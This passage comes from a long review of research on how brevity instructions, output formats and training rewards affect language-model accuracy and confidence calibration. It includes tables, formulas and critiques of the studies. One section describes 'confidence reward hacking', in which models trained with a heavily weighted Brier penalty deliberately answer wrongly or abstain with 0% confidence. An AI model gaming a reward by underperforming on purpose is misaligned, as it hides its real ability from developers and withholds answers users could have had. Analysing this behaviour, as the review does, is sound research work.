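Phare doesn't measure confidence. Rejecting a false premise is closest to abstention, and a model could invent an answer to a silly question while giving that answer a low probability. The earlier 2025 results also cover only models that don't reason before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found them no better than other models at rejecting false premises in questions. It didn't repeat the comparison between concise and neutral prompts,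 so we don't know whether brevity instructions harm later models in the same way.

### When brief answers were more accurate

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that a brevity instruction helped large models a great deal. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks and selected the 115 on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) had done better than large ones. Four large and three small models then answered those questions again, both with an ordinary prompt and with a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics.

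| | Ordinary prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, median answer in tokens | 197 | 78 |
| Large models, accuracy | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Small models, accuracy | 84.4% | 81.3% |

The large models overtook the small ones on the questions from two of the benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and the science part of MMLU. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the small models' lead stayed at about 24 points. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes by elaborating too much, except where a question requires them to connect several sentences.

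The way Hakim chose the questions could produce much of this gain even if brevity had no effect. If the questions a large model misses depend partly on accidents of wording, its score on those questions will rise when they are asked again in any different words. Small models, chosen for having done well on the same questions, should do a little worse the second time, and they did. The two reversals also rest on only 13 and 11 questions. Testing the brief prompt on all 1,485 questions would avoid this selection problem, and so would adding a control prompt that rephrased the instructions without limiting length.

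Some of the gain may still be real, and it needn't conflict with Phare. Every question in Hakim's set has a right answer, so cutting needless text could help. In Phare, the best response is often to reject the question, which an instruction to answer briefly seems to discourage. Hakim didn't measure confidence either.

### What a required format costs

A program that uses a model's answers usually needs them in a fixed format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the cost as accuracy with a free-form answer minus accuracy with a required format. They distinguish two ways to obtain the format. One is to ask for it in the prompt. The other is constrained decoding, in which software removes every next token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

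$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t)=\frac{p(x_t)\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{v\ \text{valid}}p(v)}$$

The rescaling matters to anyone who uses token probabilities to measure confidence. Suppose the format allows only "A" or "B", and the model assigns 3% to A, 1% to B and the remaining 96% to words that would begin an explanation. Rescaling raises A to 75%. A is still more likely than B, but without the restriction the model would probably have reasoned before answering, and 75% is a poor guide to how confident it would have been afterwards.

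Lee and colleagues tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles with four output formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Asking for a format lowered every model's average accuracy, by between 0.9 and 6.6 points. In a comparison that held the prompt fixed, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested showed no average loss when the prompt only asked for a format, so the researchers see the loss as a weakness of current open models rather than of structured output itself.

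Fan disputes that diagnosis in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). JSON prompts are usually longer and ask for more than ordinary ones, so Fan added a detailed prose prompt as a control. It asked for the same analysis as the JSON prompt but left the format free. The figures are percentages of hard competition mathematics problems solved.

| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON prompt |
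|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer instructions account for some of the loss in the two weaker models, and the format accounts for more. On easy school mathematics, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. Fan argues that writing valid JSON takes up some of the limited capacity a model needs for reasoning, so scores drop only when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do. On this view, the newer commercial models seemed unaffected in earlier tests because the problems were too easy for them. Fan supports this with a result on AIME problems, where Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of seven problems out of 133.

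It is hard to tell from accuracy which model had "capacity" to spare, because Sonnet and Haiku did equally well with the short prompt. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the token limit. Lee and colleagues tested the same model and found that its accuracy rose by about a point when they asked for a format. Fan's token limit and much more demanding JSON prompt probably explain much of the disagreement. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more persuasive, because it still lost 28 points with four times the token limit and no unfinished answers.

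Fan also compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini on the same problems:

| Kind of output | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, with no required fields | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with many required fields | 34% | 852 |
| Forced call to an external function | 10% | 328 |

The accuracy loss in JSON mode could be due to chance, but the losses in the other two formats could not. Answers with many required fields were longer than the free-form ones and much less accurate, so brevity can't explain that loss. The forced function call produced the shortest and least accurate answers. It made the model submit its result immediately, with no visible reasoning first.

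Both papers recommend letting the model reason freely and formatting the answer afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. However, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whom Fan cites, found no causal effect of format in 43 of the 48 scenarios they examined.

Neither paper measured confidence, so we can't tell whether the models became more overconfident or would have reported lower confidence because they had skipped the reasoning.

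### Concentrated answers are not overconfident answers

Asking for JSON can also change which answer a model gives when many answers are equally good. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026), each model responded to 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", first in plain text and then in several formats. Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal against the answers of the other 43 models. If a share $q$ of those answers match, the surprisal is

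$$s=-\log_2 q$$

so an answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter scores 2. (A small adjustment keeps the score finite when nothing matches.) A lower average means that models agree with each other more.

Answering in JSON lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer matched roughly 33% of the other models' answers instead of 29%. On the most open prompt, "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. XML had about the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools is mainly responsible, because models learn to write JSON and XML when they call other programs.

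Overconfidence is a gap between confidence and accuracy, and this result doesn't show that JSON makes models overconfident. Any tree is a correct answer to these prompts, so a model that always answers "oak" is as accurate as one that names a different tree on each attempt. If we asked the first model how likely its answer was to be a real tree, 100% would be perfectly calibrated.

Surprisal also depends on what other models answer, so it can fall without any model becoming more certain. A model that always answers "ginkgo" in plain text and "oak" in JSON is completely consistent in both formats, but its surprisal drops sharply because other models answer "oak" more often. Something like this seems to explain much of the result. GPT-5.6 Terra named mango in all 20 plain-text attempts and apple in all 20 JSON ones. On average, the number of distinct answers a model gave, divided by its number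 of attempts, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39.

That second figure is more relevant to calibration, because a format that made a model give the same answer more often would raise any confidence estimate based on agreement among repeated answers. The small change here suggests that JSON wouldn't raise such estimates by much, but testing whether the extra agreement was justified would require questions with right and wrong answers.

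### Confidence inside answer tags

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy under a rigid format, in an experiment mainly about abstention. Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, to decline questions nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a price will be higher in 30 days. To check for needless refusals, Aggarwal also tested the model on questions it could answer from data in the prompt, such as whether a market indicator was above 42.6.

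One version of the prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and it did so in all 288 responses. Another asked only for a decision and a probability inside answer tags, and none of its 288 responses contained any reasoning. These are the results on the answerable questions:

| | With reasoning | Answer tags only |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 90% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 57.2% |
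| Confidence minus accuracy | about −6 points | +27 points |

Half the questions had the answer yes and half had the answer no, so an accuracy of 57.2% is only a little better than chance. The model was slightly underconfident when it reasoned and badly overconfident when it didn't. Under the tags, its stated confidence fell by about six points and its accuracy fell by nearly 39, so the drop in accuracy caused all of the overconfidence. Falling accuracy also caused most of the overconfidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

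The model's confidence moved so little because of the probabilities in its fine-tuning examples, not because of the tags. The probability of "yes" was always 90 when the answer was yes and 10 when it was no, so every example answer had 90% confidence. Aggarwal concludes that these hard-coded targets anchored the numbers, and that 84.0% doesn't represent a graded belief. The model did sometimes write 50, 60, 70 or 80, so it wasn't merely copying, but none of its examples paired an uncertain answer with a less extreme probability. Fine-tuning does seem to have damaged calibrated confidence here, but the cause was the fixed probabilities in the examples, not training for brevity.

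The two prompts also came with different sets of cases, as Aggarwal acknowledges, so the format may not explain all of the drop in accuracy. The figures under the tags pool 409 answers from seven trained versions of one model to the same 72 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 409 independent answers would be. Testing the model under the same tags before fine-tuning would show how much of the overconfidence was already there.

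The tags affected abstention too. With room to reason, the trained models reliably declined most of the unanswerable questions. Under the tags, several of them instead asked for a web search, which could not have shown future outcomes. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, committed to an answer on all 48 of the cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with the most data, and its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%. Of the three other versions with the same training recipe, one also committed on all 48 but gave no probabilities, one committed on 12, and one on none, so the failure varies a lot between runs.

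### Confidence inside JSON

Models without this fine-tuning gave more reassuring results in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026). Cook and Song had eleven open models sort texts into categories, such as the topic of a message or the intent of a bank customer, with between 3 and 151 categories to choose from. The models didn't reason first. In some versions they wrote a JSON object with a category and a confidence, and in others the researchers read confidence from token probabilities. The table gives averages that leave out the two smallest Llama models:

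| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in JSON on a five-step verbal scale | 0.723 | 0.150 | 0.636 |
| Stated in JSON as a percentage | 0.722 | 0.212 | 0.658 |
| Agreement among ten plain-text answers | 0.724 | 0.254 | 0.569 |
| Token probabilities of the categories, plain text | 0.723 | 0.223 | 0.764 |
| Token probabilities of the categories, JSON | 0.713 | 0.222 | 0.760 |

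Cook and Song report that stated confidence is the best calibrated, but this holds only for the verbal scale, which runs from "Not at all confident" (counted as 20%) to "Completely confident" (100%). Confidence stated as a percentage was about as well calibrated as token probabilities. Even the verbal scale had an ECE of 0.150, which is a sizeable error.

The models' stated confidence was also much worse than their token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cook and Song warn against choosing a method by its calibration alone.

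The last two rows of the table are more useful for judging the effect of format because they use the same category scoring for plain text and JSON. ECE was nearly identical (0.223 and 0.222), and accuracy differed by one point. JSON by itself therefore barely affected calibration in these tests. The models answered directly in both conditions, so JSON did not remove any reasoning, whereas Aggarwal's answer tags removed reasoning that the model needed.

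A fixed format seems most likely to cause overconfidence when it stops a model from working out an answer. GPT-4o-mini would be a good test case because JSON reduced its accuracy so much on hard mathematics. The experiment would ask it for a percentage confidence with each answer under three conditions: free text, JSON containing the reasoning, and free reasoning followed by JSON. If its confidence fell along with its accuracy in the second condition, the format would have made it less capable without making it more overconfident.

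## How released models express doubt, and how readers take it

Developers rarely disclose whether they rewarded brevity in training, so when a released model sounds overconfident, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a length penalty, a biased reward model, right-or-wrong scoring or an instruction in the prompt. Studies of released models, the only kind most people use, can still show how often users see any sign of doubt and how much they trust a short answer.

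### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested 142 factual questions on five open models: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the name needed to answer it. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers recorded whether each reply was right and whether it contained a hedge. The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were.

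When the name was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise guessed. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The table shows how many answers contained a hedge:

| Question | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Name missing | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Both | 11.1% | 24.7% |

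75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions included a note that something was missing or an explicit assumption about who the subject was.

A hedge did mean something when it appeared. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with about 44% of all answers. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so the absence of a hedge told a user very little. Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for wording as a sign of error. If we only distinguish hedged from unhedged answers, the figure is

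$$0.5+\frac{0.247-0.111}{2}\approx 0.57$$

Hedges this rare can't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the score would have reached only 0.62, because three-quarters of the errors also contained no hedge.

The 75.3% probably overstates how often the answers expressed no doubt. The researchers counted "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, although both words express some doubt. The two raters also agreed poorly on this part of the coding at first, and reached perfect agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. More importantly for the question of brevity, the system prompt told every model to answer "accurately and concisely". That instruction may have removed some hedges, and the researchers didn't test the models without it.

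The rates also varied between models. Gemma 3 27B left 80.9% of its wrong answers unhedged and Gemma 4 31B left 60.8%, a difference of 20 percentage points between two Google models of similar size. Google may have changed how it rewarded length, confidence or something else. The newer model may also just hedge more often, whether it is right or wrong.

None of this measures calibration. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, so we can't tell whether the models were overconfident or just didn't express their uncertainty.

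### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. They showed six open models an MMLU question with one of the four options given as the answer, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer's text was the same in both versions, so its length and wording can't explain the difference in confidence.

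| Source of confidence | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Verbal scale | 0.268 | 0.261 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. The extra confidence in stated percentages was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The researchers supplied the models' "own" answers, inserting all four options in turn. The model would never have chosen many of these, so the effect may be smaller for answers a model really gives. And because three-quarters of the inserted answers are wrong, lowering confidence in all of them will improve ECE, even if the models get no better at telling which answers are wrong.

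This bias could account for part of the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues' model had from the start, because the model rated guesses it had just made. The bias would also affect the runs without a length penalty, so it can't explain the difference between runs unless the penalty made it stronger. Showing each trained version its own guesses in the user's turn would test that.

### Wrong answers tend to be longer

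Some extra confidence in short answers could be justified, because short answers are more often right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well answer length alone predicts errors. Across three sets of factual questions, a wrong answer was longer than a right one about 67% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Mistral 7B. Length was a better sign of error than hedging was in Sadi and colleagues' data, though the models and questions differed. Refusals may explain part of the link between length and error, because they counted as wrong and a sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is usually longer than a name.

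The difference in length between right and wrong responses is much larger in reasoning models. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports these average lengths in tokens. The last column covers the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Model | MATH500, right / wrong | AIME24, right / wrong | MMLU, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
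| DeepSeek 7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong responses were longer in all twelve comparisons. The MMLU figures for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, look unreliable. The sample counts imply that it got only 24% of the questions right, about the same as guessing among four options, yet it solved 80% of MATH500, so the grading probably missed many right answers.

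Zhang and colleagues found that models write more when they are unsure, which is one possible reason for the pattern. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that in Zhang's experiments GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even when told to be concise. If uncertainty does lengthen answers, a short answer from a model that wasn't pushed to be brief suggests that it had little doubt, often with good reason.

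Reinforcement learning may add to the pattern. Fatemi and colleagues analysed PPO, which averages its loss over the tokens of a response. The reward arrives at the last token, and its influence shrinks by a factor $d$ (usually 0.95) for each token further back. For a response of $T$ tokens, the loss is roughly proportional to

$$L\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-d)}$$

where $R$ is the reward minus what the algorithm predicted just before the end. Take a wrong answer with $R=-0.5$. Its loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so a longer failure costs less. For a right answer with $R=+0.5$, the loss is −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.001 at 10,000, so the shorter one does better. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems it never solved, its loss fell as its responses grew longer.

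This can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same link between length and errors in models without reinforcement learning. Still, the length of an answer partly reflects how a model was trained, as well as how unsure it was. Length also depends on who seems to be asking. In Sadi and colleagues' tests on medical questions, answers were about 45% longer when the user opened with a line such as "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this" than when the user gave no identity.

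### Why the correlation doesn't predict the effect of shortening

Question difficulty alone can produce the whole correlation between length and error. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 200 tokens each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 1,000 tokens each and gets 40 right. Its wrong answers average 886 tokens and its right ones 446, even though right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions are the same length.

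Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 200 tokens each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions at greater length and gets 40 right. A reader who has 90% confidence in a 200-token answer is calibrated. Now suppose a length penalty cuts the hard answers to 200 tokens too, and the model gets only 25 of them right. Of the 200 short answers, 115 are now right, or 57.5%, so a reader who still has 90% confidence in a short answer is overconfident by more than 30 points. The same would be true of a model that had learned to treat its own short answers as a sign that it knew. Short answers had been a sign of accuracy because the model wrote more when a question was hard, and the penalty stopped it from doing so.

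Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question, and they found that the advantage of shorter answers shrank under a sustained length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues, however, report that a second round of reinforcement learning, on a few problems the model could at least sometimes solve, made its reasoning much shorter without lowering accuracy.

Comparing released models also can't isolate the effect of concision training on calibration. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, and the typical excess length differed about tenfold between models. But those models also differ in size, data and other parts of their training, so a link between excess length and calibration would have many possible causes.

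Their score, YapScore, also shows how a measure of brevity can work against caution. It counts the characters in a reply beyond those in a minimal correct answer, with a minimum of zero, whether or not the reply is correct. One of the test questions asks for the capital of Australia. If the minimal answer is "Canberra", then "It is probably Canberra." scores 16, while the wrong answer "Sydney" scores 0, the best possible score. Borisov and colleagues deliberately designed the score to measure length separately from correctness. But a developer who trained a model to lower its YapScore without also checking accuracy would be penalising hedges directly.

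### How readers respond to length and wording

A confident answer does harm mainly when someone believes it, and people don't judge an answer by its hedges alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much people trusted answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

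Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained information about reliability that was missing from the explanations. Participants also trusted the answers to multiple-choice questions too much. However, accuracy was only 50% to 63% because the researchers had chosen questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected more.

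In a second experiment, 179 participants saw replies that varied in the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and in the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while replies with no explanation had about 9.

People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt, and more when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference by about four to one. The researchers fixed each answer before generating its explanations, so length could not have affected accuracy here. In ordinary use the problem may be worse, because longer answers are more often wrong and people may trust them more.

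Removing "I'm not sure" from an answer should therefore raise readers' trust, but removing the explanation should lower it, and training for brevity could do both. A short answer without hedges may express more certainty than a long, cautious one and still persuade fewer people. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. Steyvers and colleagues found overwhelming statistical evidence for the effect of wording and strong evidence for the effect of length, but the strength of the evidence doesn't show how large either effect is.

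Their second experiment also didn't test bare answers like "Canberra", which training for brevity is likely to produce, because every reply stated how sure the model was. Readers might take a bare answer as a sign of confidence, or as a sign that the model hadn't given the question much thought. A fairly inexpensive study would settle this by showing people the same answers with and without an explanation, and with and without a hedge.

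Users respond to a chatbot's tone as well as the length of its answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a conversational reply seems tailored to the person asking. Training for brevity may remove some of that friendly phrasing, which could make users more sceptical. But a brief answer can still be friendly, and the experiment did not test the effect of length.

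A drop in trust would protect readers only if it matched the drop in accuracy. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the stronger penalty lowered trivia accuracy by 15 points but made answers only about a sixth shorter. Readers seem unlikely to trust an answer 15 points less because it is that much shorter, especially if it has also lost its hedges.

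## Training that keeps confidence calibrated, and whether answers can stay short

A short answer would mislead readers less if it included a reliable percentage for the model's confidence. Several groups have trained models to give one by changing the reward. If a model can learn calibrated confidence and still answer briefly, brevity alone doesn't cause overconfidence, and a better reward might have prevented the harm that Lamparth and colleagues found.

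### A reward for honest percentages

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for correctness. The second subtracts the Brier score for that one answer.

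Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states its confidence as $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in all three rows. For any chance $p$ of being right, the average RLCR reward works out as

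$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

so the model does best by stating $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues used a version of GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They had removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model trained on many it couldn't answer reliably. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets.

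| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. It had never practised stating its confidence during training, and part of RLCR's advantage may come from giving the model that practice.

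The ECE of 0.03 also makes RLCR's confidence estimates look more informative than they are. A model that stated 62% confidence for every answer and was right about 62% of the time would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its percentages distinguish right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE of 0.21 is still high.

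### Taking the reasoning about doubt away

RLCR normally has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, which makes the output longer. Damani and colleagues also told the trained models to leave the analysis out, or to add it, and counted the tokens:

| Training | Analysis of uncertainty | HotpotQA tokens | Accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar sets, tokens | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
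| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 300 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 179 | 0.26 |
| Correctness alone | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 221 | 0.39 |
| Correctness alone | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 |

Without the analysis, the RLCR model wrote less than half as much and its ECE rose by 0.06. The model trained for correctness alone wrote slightly less than that, but its ECE was another 0.28 higher. The reward therefore affected calibration far more than length did, which is good evidence that a model can give a calibrated percentage in a fairly short output.

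This is weaker evidence about training for brevity, because the model was prompted to be brief only after training. The RLCR model learned to give confidence percentages while writing long analyses. A model trained under a length penalty from the start might never write those analyses and might learn less about when it is wrong.

### A replication and a less favourable comparison

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with a reward of $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. Since $2q-q^2=1-(1-q)^2$, this is the same reward as RLCR's. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 0.345 to 0.358. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

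The improvement is large on every measure. The Brier score, for example, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 36% confidence every time would have scored about 0.23, so this model did learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. The reported starting overconfidence gap (0.523) is oddly larger than the starting ECE, so the paper may define the gap differently.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, had less success with this kind of reward. When they varied the weight on the Brier term, calibration and accuracy traded off, and no weight consistently improved both. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with either RLCR or plain GRPO. On AIME24, the RLCR model was more overconfident than the GRPO model, scoring 0.243 versus 0.108 on a version of ECE that counts only the bins where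 confidence exceeds accuracy.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because RLCR's confidence is the percentage the model wrote, while GRPO's comes from a probe, a small network trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. On the easier MATH-500, which method does better depends on the measure. RLCR had a lower ECE (0.065 against GRPO's 0.203), but all of GRPO's error was underconfidence. The AIME24 result still suggests that confidence percentages learned at one level of difficulty may be too high on harder problems.

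### How models game confidence rewards

Giving the Brier term too much weight can backfire. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and states 40% confidence. Its Brier penalty averages 0.24, so its average reward under RLCR is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. Doubling the weight on the Brier term lowers that to 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, and using the Brier term alone lowers it to −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores exactly 0 under all three rewards, which is higher than the calibrated answer's average under the last two.

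*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this confidence reward hacking and works out when it pays. With a weight $k$ on the Brier term, an honest answer earns on average

$$p-k\,p(1-p)=p\,(1-k+kp)$$

which is never negative if $k$ is at most 1. With $k=2$ it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. RLCR sits exactly at the safe limit, so a developer who turns the weight up to get better calibration creates a reason to fail on purpose.

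The paper tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. These are accuracies on HotpotQA questions with some passages removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |

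The doubled weight reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. But the size of the drop was hard to predict. On one set of mathematics problems it brought accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty, and on another it did little harm.

Some of the models abstained by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might well prefer that to a guess with a 40% chance of being right. But the developer should deliberately choose the confidence below which a model abstains, and abstention shouldn't extend to questions the model can answer.

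The paper also describes safe rewards, which penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% lowers the average reward by about 0.08 and stating 40% lowers it by about 0.04, whereas the Brier penalty is 0.04 for either. This suits a developer who fears overconfidence more than excess caution. However, on the harder mathematics set, accuracy on easy problems was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

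### Putting the required confidence in the prompt

Another approach lets the user choose how sure the model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and penalizing a wrong answer by $t/(1-t)$. An earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds failed because the model behaved the same at all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

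In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1, 1, −9 and −9 at 0.9. After the division, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases, so they no longer reflect the size of the penalty. The size still affects the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare.

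He and colleagues removed the division. That exposed training to large penalties at high thresholds (99 points at 0.99), so they multiplied the rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer scores $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. The multiplier is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't change when answering has a positive expected reward.

The resulting model, built on Qwen3-4B, abstained more often at higher thresholds. Averaged over eight tests, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 0.9 threshold. When the prompt required it to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model trained for correctness alone.

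On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, the method largely failed to meet its targets. Accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.381 on average, compared with 0.389 after training for correctness alone. The model abstained more often but still answered far too many questions it didn't know the answer to. This weakness matters for short factual answers, where Lamparth and colleagues found harm.

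### Showing doubt in few words

None of the rewards described so far penalizes length, but they do show that a model can express doubt in few words. A percentage takes a handful of tokens, and "60%" is about as long as "100%", so a length penalty doesn't favor the higher number. A threshold in the prompt adds no words to the answer, and neither does a probe, which Wang and colleagues use to read confidence in the method they recommend.

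Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a short "uncertain" tag in its reasoning whenever it reached a doubtful step. A right answer earned 5 points without the tag and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the tag and 0 with it. By those numbers, the tag pays when

$$3.5p>5p-2(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } p<\tfrac{4}{7}$$

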